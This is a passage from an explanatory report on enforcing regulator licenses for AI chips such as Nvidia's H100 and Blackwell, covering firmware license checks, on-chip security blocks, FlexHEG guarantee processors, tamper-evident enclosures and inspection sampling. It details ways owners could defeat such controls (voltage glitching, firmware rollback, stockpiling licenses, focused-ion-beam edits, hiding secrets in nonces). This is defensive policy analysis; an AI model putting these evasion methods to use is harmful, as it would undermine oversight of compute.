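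An outage on the regulator's side could stop every honest owner from using their chips, as it could with decryption keys that need regular renewal. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would give technicians time to restore contact.

### Years, a laboratory and spare chips

A technician at a cloud company who wants to steal a tenant's model has to attack while the model is on the machine. If the attack breaks the machine, the tenant notices and the model is gone. This makes it fairly reasonable for Nvidia to exclude sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. *PAL\*M* excludes all physical attacks, even swapping one GPU for another.

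An owner doesn't face these constraints. It has the chips for years, can equip a laboratory and hire specialists, and can practice on spares. Destroying a chip while opening its package would end the technician's theft, but an owner with 10,000 GPUs could destroy 50 while learning and still have 99.5% of them.

There is also no tenant to notice the attack, although the owner's staff might report it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. They also point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify cars to cheat on emissions tests.

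The owner could try to read secrets out of the chip, disturb it while it checks a license, or alter the circuits that enforce the result. These attacks use tools similar to those chip makers need to find manufacturing faults, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that the tools are getting cheaper. Modern chips are harder to alter because their features are so small and numerous, but this also makes alterations harder to detect.

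CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that companies don't usually design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This appears to be true of the H100, whose security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a RAND report quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar problem with TEEs even in ordinary use, a "persistent mismatch" between their threat models and real adversaries.

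### One broken chip or thousands

The regulator does have one large advantage, because an owner who wants to escape licensing gains only the computing power of the chips it unlocks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the owner could have to modify thousands or even millions of chips. Someone stealing a model may need to break only one, because the weights are easy to copy afterwards.

At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 GPUs would take almost four months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The same run would take 1,000 unlocked GPUs a little over three years, and 100 of them more than 30 years.

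Unlocking the chips also takes time, during which they become outdated. If, for illustration, one machine needed a day to unlock each chip, unlocking all 10,000 would take 27 years. Ten machines would take almost three years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation comes out. The regulator should therefore care more about how hard it is to unlock the ten-thousandth chip than the first.

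Petrie tries to make such attacks harder by spreading thousands of separate locks across each chip. In computer security, an attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to defeat many locks without damaging the circuits around them.

This advantage applies only to attacks that the owner has to repeat on every chip. A flaw in the license-checking software could unlock all 10,000 GPUs at once. If the chips shared a secret for making licenses, an owner who read it from one chip could also unlock the rest. Petrie's main design avoids the shared secret by storing on each chip only a public key, which can be used to check licenses but not to create them.

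Some violations also need few chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that breaking rules on developing AI would require many compromised chips, but that a few might be enough to fine-tune or run a finished model illegally. An owner could also break a low limit on training with few chips, since 100 unlocked GPUs would be enough to reach the strict treaty threshold within months.

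### Which attackers to plan for

Petrie designs mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The project aims to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. For 10,000 chips, it could spend an average of $100,000 each, including the purchase price, so a lock that cost only a few thousand dollars per chip to defeat would not stop it.

In his more ambitious threat model, a state has the chips and attacks them openly. It may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. It may also have helped design or manufacture the chips, which would give it a chance to weaken the lock before anyone bought them.

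CNAS distinguishes three situations by how much attackers spend and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial situation, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend heavily but still hide what they do. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

A cloud company that fears prosecution probably belongs in the first group, and a state that secretly cheats on a treaty belongs in the second. A faction trying to seize power might start covertly and stop hiding once it controlled the police and the courts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state could put hundreds of people on a covert effort and thousands of experts on an open one.

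### Preventing tampering or making it evident

Researchers disagree about how strong the chip's physical protection needs to be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and money to tamper with it successfully. A tamper-evident chip, like a medicine bottle with a seal, lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has tampered with it, but doesn't prevent the tampering.

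*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sets a higher standard by proposing to seal each AI chip, together with a processor that checks its work, in an enclosure that even a highly motivated state couldn't break into. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The report calls for rules that the chip itself enforces because the threat of punishment doesn't deter everyone. Terrorists may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it.

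*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. It says protection against companies and well-funded private groups only has to make tampering more expensive than obeying the rules. Protection against states has to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, as seals do at nuclear sites. According to the paper, altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a very capable state. A back door that a state inserts during design or manufacturing is a greater concern in the paper, since it would affect an entire production run, and an enclosure added afterwards wouldn't remove it.

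Petrie and Aarne are less confident that physical attacks won't scale. They think a state could set up a systematic process for disabling the locks, depending on how often attempts succeeded and what they cost. They also think states can probably break today's best enclosures, but that the cost per chip is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that nobody has built the leading designs for AI chips or tested them against physical attacks. Its claim about thousands of chips is plausible but based on judgment rather than measurement.

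The right standard also depends on what the regulator wants to know or prevent. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done. They say that guaranteeing what chips will do requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets past the lock. Outside authorization is a guarantee about what chips will do. Tamper evidence can still support it against a company or a covert state, because both fear discovery, but it does little against an owner willing to break the seals openly and keep using the chips.

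The higher standard would be harder on honest owners. If a seal breaks by accident, the owner has to explain it to an inspector, but if a self-disabling enclosure is triggered by mistake, the owner loses a GPU. Sealed enclosures would also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

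### What inspectors would have to do

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it. Inspectors need to know which chips each owner has and where, and the owner has to let them in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a visit could work. The inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identifiers, the data center's operator gives them access, and they examine the chips for tampering. Visits should come at random times and at short notice, and cameras could monitor the chips between visits.

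If the lab had tampered with 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an owner who wants a lot of unlicensed computing, but unlikely to catch someone who needs to break only a single chip to steal a secret. These figures assume that the inspectors recognize tampering and that the lab shows them the chips they selected. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could report a small number of chips as "lost".

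The visits also have to be frequent enough to catch a run in progress. Monthly visits could catch a run of 10²⁶ operations, but even weekly visits could miss one that stopped at the strict treaty threshold, which all 10,000 GPUs together would reach in little more than a day.

Inspection on this scale has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. The draft combines inspectors, cameras and mechanisms on the chips. If these can't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually verify that they stay off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that physical access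 can often make up for technology that isn't ready. But the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't switch off their facilities remotely.

Tamper-proof chips would need fewer inspections, but they would still need some. Aarne and Petrie list the conditions under which a regulator wouldn't even need a register of chips. Every chip would have to be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself when attacked, and its lock would have to block every violation. It would also have to be true that nobody had enough unlocked chips to matter. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on such chips.

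Inspectors would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If each chip has a probability *p* of selection and *n* chips are compromised, the chance of selecting at least one compromised chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 compromised chips, this gives 63%. That is too low to rely on alone, and the test still has to find the flaw. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacturing.

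A chip that fails closed would give inspectors more leverage than the IAEA has. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's license only after auditors had received evidence that the owner was obeying the rules. The regulator could also make inspections a condition of renewal. An owner who turned the inspectors away would keep only the allowance already on its chips. Once that ran out, the owner would have to break the locks on thousands of chips to continue a large run.

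## Could firmware make today's chips require an outside license?

An H100 already blocks some things its owner might want to do. If the lab's engineers wrote their own firmware for the GPUs the lab owns, perhaps to get around a power limit, secure boot would reject it because it lacked Nvidia's signature. Nvidia doesn't own, operate or rent these GPUs, so the lab depends on an outside party to authorize their firmware.

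The GPU's security processor completes its own secure boot before the server's driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The owner's software therefore has no chance to interfere with that boot. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the V100, two data-center generations before the H100, and later added a way to revoke firmware.

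This authorization covers firmware but not workloads. But Nvidia could write and sign new firmware that lets a chip compute only with a regulator's permission. If today's chips could run it, nobody would have to wait years for new hardware.

### A license, a meter and a way to stop the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* summarizes three core components of a licensing scheme that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND identified in January 2024: a license, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out.

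A regulator could meter a chip's use in several ways. Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to the thresholds in laws and treaties. Counting the data that crosses NVLink targets jobs that span many GPUs. Clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) and electricity show only how much the chip has been used. Using several meters at once makes tampering harder, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

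The throttling can also be partial. For example, a GPU without a license might lose its fast links to other GPUs but keep working on its own.

License checks can work in a commercial product. Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra features on its chips.

### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest licensing scheme that a chip maker could install through a firmware update. It meters clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. The scheme is meant to switch whole chips on or off, so the firmware wouldn't need to detect what a chip was computing. The paper's sample license permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles on one particular chip. At 2 billion cycles per second, the license would last just under six days.

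For the lab's 10,000 GPUs, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The lab sends the regulator a list of its GPUs' identity numbers.
2. For each GPU, the regulator signs a small file that states which chip the license is for, how many clock cycles it permits, and the license's own number.
3. The GPU starts up and checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the lab can't substitute a key of its own without invalidating Nvidia's signature.
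4. The firmware looks for an unused license. It checks that the license names this GPU, that its number is higher than any the GPU has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator signed it.
5. If no license passes, the GPU reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
6. If a license passes, the GPU permanently records the license number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
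7. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the GPU halts and returns to step 4.

The file includes the GPU's identity so that the lab can't copy one license to all 10,000 GPUs, and a license number so that it can't use the same license forever. The GPUs don't need an internet connection, since the lab can request licenses by email and load the files itself. The regulator can't recall an issued license, but it can decline to sign the next one.

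Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips could have it within a year. He expected it to be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognize a particular kind of workload.

That was in April 2024, and no chip maker appears to have released such firmware since. Petrie's 2025 paper still describes firmware as the fastest route, but turns to purpose-built circuits because a sophisticated physical attack could target the firmware's single points of failure. Other researchers also look to future chips. Scher and Thiergart expect licensing to need chips that makers have hardened during manufacturing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing among the mechanisms that involve hardware changes. *Hardware-Level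 Governance of AI Compute* classifies on-chip metering as still needing research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes.

These later judgments mostly concern treaties and state adversaries, so they don't refute Petrie's. He proposed a crude switch that would make smuggling and unlicensed use harder in the meantime.

### Which parts does an H100 already have?

Petrie relied on public documents, and Nvidia has published little about the relevant parts of its chips. Some of the features he needs are documented, but the existence of others is only an inference:

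| What the design needs | Status on the H100 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the firmware's signature | Documented | Secure boot |
| A unique identity for each chip | Documented | The identity key in the fuses |
| A block on older firmware | Documented, with unclear coverage | Nvidia's product brief lists "rollback protection" |
| A usage meter | Documented, but not as a secure meter | Existing clocks and performance counters |
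| Memory that the owner can't rewrite | Inferred | Rollback protection has to store the oldest permitted version somewhere |
| Space in that memory for used licenses | Unknown | Petrie guesses at tens or hundreds of spare bits |
| A way to halt computation | Inferred | In confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until it is ready |
| A report of the oldest permitted firmware version | Unknown | Attestation covers the firmware now running |

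Most of this probably applies to Blackwell as well, since the Linux kernel documentation describes the same start-up sequence for both generations.

A license could meter use with the H100's counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware's interfaces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a hostile owner. Confidential mode also turns the performance counters off, so a regulator that wanted both licensing and confidential computing could have trouble using them. Counting clock cycles instead may avoid that problem.

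Recording used licenses is harder still. If the record were in the rewritable memory chip that holds the confidential-mode setting, the lab could copy the memory's contents before using a license and write them back afterwards. The GPU would then accept the same license again. A signature on the record wouldn't help, because the old copy would have a valid signature too.

Petrie proposes using fuses, which a chip can burn once and never restore. If the GPU burns a fuse for each license, the license count can only go up. But nobody outside Nvidia knows how many spare fuses the GPU has.

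### How much computing remains after a refusal?

When the regulator stops issuing licenses, the lab can keep computing until its current ones run out. In the worst case for the regulator, it has just renewed them all:

operations left = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × license length

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. The earlier examples assumed 100%, but 40% is more realistic. For 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second, that gives 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in total, and a 30-day license lasts 2.6 million seconds:

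| License length | Operations left | Licenses per chip for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Licenses per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 61 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 42 | 261 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ | 290 | 1,826 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²² | about 6,900 | about 43,800 |

With 30-day licenses, the lab could lose its permission and still train an entire model with about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One-day licenses would allow a thirtieth as much computation, about a third of the strict treaty threshold. If the lab lost permission at a random point in the license period, it could do half as much computation on average.

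The regulator also has to consider how close the run is to finishing. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days. If licenses last 30 days and the regulator discovers a danger in the last few weeks of the run, the lab might be able to finish before its license expires.

The meter counts clock cycles, so the license limits running time rather than the number of operations. If the lab's engineers raised utilization from 40% to 60%, they would get 50% more computing from the same license.

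Short licenses therefore look much better for the regulator, but today's chips may not have enough fuses for them. If each license burns one fuse, monthly licenses need 61 fuses over five years, which might be available, but daily licenses need 1,826. For new chips, Petrie sets aside 2,000 one-time bits per lock for this purpose, far more than he thinks an existing chip has to spare. With firmware on today's chips, the regulator might have to issue licenses that last for weeks.

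Restarts use up fuses too. In the 2024 design, a GPU that loses power also loses the rest of its license. A GPU that restarted once a week would use 100 fuses in less than two years. Honest owners would also want spare licenses to avoid idle GPUs after restarts, and a dishonest owner could save the spares to use after the regulator refused to issue more. One spare 30-day license per GPU would double the computing possible after a refusal to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Petrie suggests that the regulator should issue more licenses only after receiving attested evidence that the GPU has used its earlier ones. That would limit the stockpile, but owners would still need spares for restarts.

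He also describes a variant that needs no record of old licenses. At start-up, the GPU creates a request with a fresh nonce and accepts only a signed reply to that request. This makes daily or hourly licenses possible on a chip with no spare fuses. Daily renewal for 10,000 GPUs would mean signing a reply about every nine seconds, which a server could easily do. But a GPU that restarted while the regulator's service was down would have to wait for the service to come back.

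### Old firmware and chips already sold

The firmware on the lab's GPUs today has no license check, and its signature from Nvidia is valid. Unless something blocks old versions, the lab could install the licensing firmware to satisfy an inspector and then reinstall the old version.

Rollback protection is meant to stop a chip from running older firmware. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and that number can be raised but never lowered. The product brief that Petrie quotes covers one H100 model, on which a separate security chip checks the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may start from it. The GPU itself may also have rollback protection. When the security chip was in short supply, Nvidia sold some cards of the previous generation, Ampere, without it. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* lists rollback protection among the features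 those cards kept, and key revocation and firmware attestation among those they lost.

It is less clear which firmware the ratchet covers. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver and isn't stored in the GPU's firmware memory. If Nvidia put the license check in the GSP's firmware, the lab might be able to remove it by installing an older driver that lacks the check. The Linux kernel documentation describes a signature check on this firmware but doesn't mention a version check. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to put the license check in firmware that the ratchet covers, or make the GPU reject old GSP firmware too.

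Nvidia also helps customers go back to older firmware versions for practical reasons, such as when an update causes crashes. *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* tells administrators of Nvidia's H100 servers to set a "force update" flag, install the older version and clear the flag. *GB200 NVL Update Examples* describes a similar option for a Blackwell system. These instructions cover whole systems and don't single out the GPU's firmware, although a 2024 Nvidia guide uses the same tool to update the GPUs. However, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its security features that once they have version 1.8.0 of the Hopper server firmware, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade, or only that Nvidia won't help if something goes wrong.

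Even a perfect ratchet has no effect on a GPU that never receives the new firmware. Nvidia can set the ratchet at the factory for new chips, but owners of chips already sold decide whether to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments require installation by law. Failing that, governments could make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would prove by attestation that they had installed the firmware and moved the ratchet. Petrie is not sure whether existing attestation reports include the ratchet's value, and proposes adding it if they don't.

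A lab that refused would keep its 10,000 working GPUs, as a neocloud would if it removed Nvidia's location software. But the disadvantages of refusing would grow over time. Nvidia packages firmware with its drivers, so to avoid the license check, the lab might have to give up new drivers, along with their bug fixes and support for new software. Its GPUs would also fall behind newer ones. If every new chip required a license from 2027, the older stock might still be useful for frontier training until about 2030. Every year of delay adds to that stock, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes methods that also work on existing chips as especially valuable.

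### One check for an attacker to defeat

A programming error in the shared license check can last because the ratchet lets a GPU accept any signed version at or above the stored number. If version 12 had a flaw and Nvidia fixed it in version 13, an owner could stay on version 12. The regulator could refuse licenses to GPUs without the fix, but an owner who had found a way around the check wouldn't need licenses. The regulator might notice that the owner had stopped requesting them, unless the owner kept doing so to avoid suspicion.

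Petrie proposes thorough testing before each release, review by outside auditors, and a bug bounty that pays researchers who report flaws privately. The manufacturer could pay the bounties, which would give it a reason to write secure firmware. The license check has only a few steps, so auditors would have much less code to examine than in a complete driver.

Physical attacks don't need a programming error. In a glitching attack, someone briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or fires a laser at the chip as it checks a signature, hoping to make it skip the check. If that worked, the chip would accept a forged license. Petrie concedes that firmware alone can't prevent physical attacks, but he expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Nvidia says it has also added countermeasures against glitching.

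Shorter licenses would also force an attacker to repeat the glitch more often. If the firmware rejected any license longer than 30 days, an attacker with 10,000 GPUs would have to repeat the glitch on each one every month, or about 120,000 times a year in total. With one-day licenses, the total would be over 3.6 million. This would defeat a technician working by hand, but not someone who could build a cheap device to attach to each GPU and repeat the glitch automatically.

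The owner could also attack the meter or the halting mechanism instead of the signature check. Petrie suggests guarding against a slowed or disconnected clock by comparing several clocks on the chip and canceling the rest of the license if they disagree. He has less to suggest for protecting the halting mechanism, because the defense depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

Firmware licensing would therefore work best against thieves, smugglers and companies with a lot to lose. Stolen GPUs would stop working when their licenses ran out, and a smuggler would have to keep lying to the regulator to get new licenses. A state with a good laboratory could probably break the scheme.

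### Would Nvidia sign it?

None of this can happen unless Nvidia signs the firmware, and Nvidia has publicly opposed the idea. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. In August, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

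His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government access alone made users distrust it.

Some of Reber's objections don't apply to Petrie's design. Reber attacks controls that work without the user's knowledge, but the license requirement would be public and the owner would handle every license. He also calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw. By contrast, a manufacturer can patch software, as PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes in its summary of his argument, and it can patch firmware too.

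But Reber is right that such a control creates a single point of failure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that requiring an unexpired license even for general use effectively gives a chip a remote off-switch. An attack on the regulator's service could therefore stop the GPUs that hospitals and scientists use. The report suggests always allowing a basic set of safe activities without a license. Petrie's firmware can't recognize safe activities, though it could perhaps let unlicensed chips run slowly.

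Nvidia might agree in exchange for something valuable. Petrie thought licensing could persuade governments to let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Congress doesn't seem inclined to make this trade, since it is about to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. A law like the one Foster plans could compel Nvidia instead. Nvidia might also soften its position, as it did on location tracking, which went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds within a year.

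The regulator would still depend on Nvidia after the firmware was in use. The firmware would contain the regulator's public key, so Nvidia could replace the key or remove the license check by signing another version. Anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could do the same.

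## What would chips designed to enforce authorization contain?

In the firmware scheme, the license check is code that Nvidia can replace. A chip maker could instead build the check into a new chip's circuits, where nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. Researchers have described two such designs in detail. Petrie's embedded off-switch stops the whole chip when its license runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Petrie wrote with three co-authors, describes a design called FlexHEG that adds a second processor, which examines the chip's work and can block particular kinds of it.

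### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, among the parts of the chip that do the computing. Each block controls a simple but essential operation. His simplest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. If even some of these switches stop, the chip's results are useless.

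When the lab turns on a GPU of this kind, every block goes through the same steps:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero, so its switch doesn't work yet.
2. A random number generator inside the block produces a 128-bit nonce. Other logic on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the lab forwards them to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back.
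4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring. If the license is valid for its nonce, the block adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation of the switch uses up one unit. At zero, the switch stops until a new license arrives.

Only the blocks themselves have to be secure. If someone tampers with the logic that carries nonces and licenses around the chip, the licenses fail the check or never arrive, and the chip stops.

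The blocks have no "off" command because the owner could stop such a command from reaching the chip. For the same reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

An owner could try to disable the blocks one at a time with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits. If each block took ten minutes, for example, one machine would need 69 days to disable the 10,000 blocks on one chip, and about 1,900 years to do the same to the lab's 10,000 GPUs. The owner might instead try to avoid the blocks by writing programs that use only the parts of the chip without them. To prevent this, Petrie would have auditors check that every data path in the chip's layout passes through several blocks.

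### How much space the locks need

The circuit that verifies signatures takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would account for:

40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this budget tight, arguing that a secure block also needs glitch detectors and circuits that don't leak secrets through their timing or power use. Leakage matters less for the main design, because a block that only verifies signatures holds no secret. Glitch detectors would still take up space, as would the duplicate counters that Petrie himself suggests. If these additions made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5% of the transistors,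 and 2,000 blocks would use 0.5%.

A lack of space is therefore unlikely to rule out the design. Placing thousands of extra circuits in a tightly timed layout may be harder than finding room for them, and Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the chip's physical design.

### Could an owner use a license twice?

A license is valid for one nonce, so it could work again only if the same nonce came up again. Petrie estimates the chance of this by counting all the licenses a regulator might issue in five years. His total is about 36 trillion, but he lists 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block per day, which makes only 3.65 trillion. The larger total fits the 10,000 blocks per chip that he uses to calculate the area:

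10⁴ blocks × 10⁶ chips × 2 licenses per day × 1,825 days = 3.65 × 10¹³ licenses

There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then:

3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻²⁵

With 1,000 blocks per chip, the chance would be ten times smaller. The slip makes no practical difference, because an attacker who drew a new nonce every second for a year from every block on 10,000 chips would have about a 3-in-10-billion chance of a match.

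An attacker would do better to interfere with the random number generator so that it repeats numbers. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that the result stays unpredictable if one source fails.

The number of blocks has more effect on communication. Petrie estimates that each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is again consistent with roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 16 bytes per nonce, each chip would send 160 kilobytes. The lab's 10,000 GPUs would together send 1.6 gigabytes at each renewal, and the regulator would have to sign 100 million licenses. If renewal were daily, the regulator would sign almost 1,200 licenses per second, compared with one every nine seconds in the firmware scheme.

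Petrie notes that owners of data centers without an internet connection may worry about letting nonces out. Nonces are random numbers, which look just like encrypted data, so a chip with a hidden back door could send out secrets disguised as nonces. Leaking a two-terabyte model at 1.6 gigabytes a day would take more than three years, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in two nonces.

### When one kind of lock fails

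Ten thousand identical blocks would share any flaw in their design. If someone learned to forge the regulator's signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer, every block would accept the forgeries. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use other signature methods, and some would replace the random nonce with a stored counter. Others would share a secret key with the regulator and use encryption that is less vulnerable to quantum computers.

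One variant uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the regulator a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of these bits, and the license must contain them. Petrie expects a block to need about 100 monthly licenses over five years, allowing for some restarts, so the licenses would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would typically still have to guess 25 of the 50 bits in a new request. Trying all 34 million or so combinations would take roughly a year at one guess per second. An attacker who could keep restarting the block until the nonce selected mostly known bits would need fewer guesses.

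### A processor that checks the work

Petrie's blocks can't distinguish a weather forecast from a forbidden training run. FlexHEG is designed to do so by placing a guarantee processor next to the AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that detects tampering.

In theory, the lab could prove some claims about its work without new hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data behind it. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

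For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favor an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. It can read this traffic and block it. They think outside engineers could most easily build one into the network card, which already encrypts traffic and can read the GPU's memory directly. Data centers can also replace this card without changing the GPU, and Amazon is already designing its own for Nvidia's racks.

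Nvidia's confidential mode stops other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory, so Nvidia would have to change this tenant protection before this kind of guarantee processor could use it to check owners. The card doesn't carry the NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same rack, so it would need to read their memory to determine what they were doing together.

The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, one of which might block any training run above 10²⁶ operations unless the regulator has signed an approval. The processor accepts only authorized updates, so the lab can't delete that rule, but it could decline to install an update that added a new one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the processor should block the chip unless the firmware is updated regularly, for instance every three months. In three months, the lab's 10,000 GPUs could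 do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations under the old rules, assuming 40% utilization. A regulator responding to an emergency would want a shorter interval.

### Counting the operations in a run

To enforce a limit on training, the guarantee processors have to work out how much computation went into a model that thousands of GPUs trained together. Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which each processor keeps a list of how much computation each GPU contributed to its data. When one GPU sends data to another, its processor attaches the list. The receiving processor adds any new GPUs to its own list and keeps the higher number for those already on it.

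For example, GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 operations and A would add its own 2,000 again, for a total of 5,000. If the list has a separate entry for each GPU, A's copy shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which adds up to the correct 3,000. A list covering a million GPUs would take up only about 30 megabytes.

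The lab could cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could confirm where large amounts of incoming data came from. Alternatively, the processors could accept only data that is at least three months old. A lab that wanted 10²⁷ operations under a limit of 10²⁶ would then need ten runs separated by nine three-month waits, a total of more than two years.

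The guarantee processor also has to verify that the GPU did the operations it reports. It could repeat a random sample of them and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Their order-of-magnitude estimate is that encrypting all traffic at NVLink speed would take the equivalent of roughly another 3% of an H100.

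### The enclosure

All of this depends on keeping the owner's tools away from the guarantee processor. One kind of enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls and sensors that measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling the chip when the sensors detect an intrusion, using either charged capacitors that send a destructive voltage through it or thousands of tiny one-time switches that permanently alter its circuits. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy it. Erasing the secret keys would protect a tenant's data, but an owner who wanted only the computing power might be able to use the chip without them.

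Companies already sell sealed devices for protecting cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the relevant American standard. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though attackers did break an older IBM device. But an enclosure for AI chips would also have to remove up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and its openings for air or cooling liquid could let an attacker's tools in. According to a 2025 talk announcement from the security conference BSides Las Vegas, someone with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract its secrets even while it runs.

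### Refusing a chip or refusing a workload

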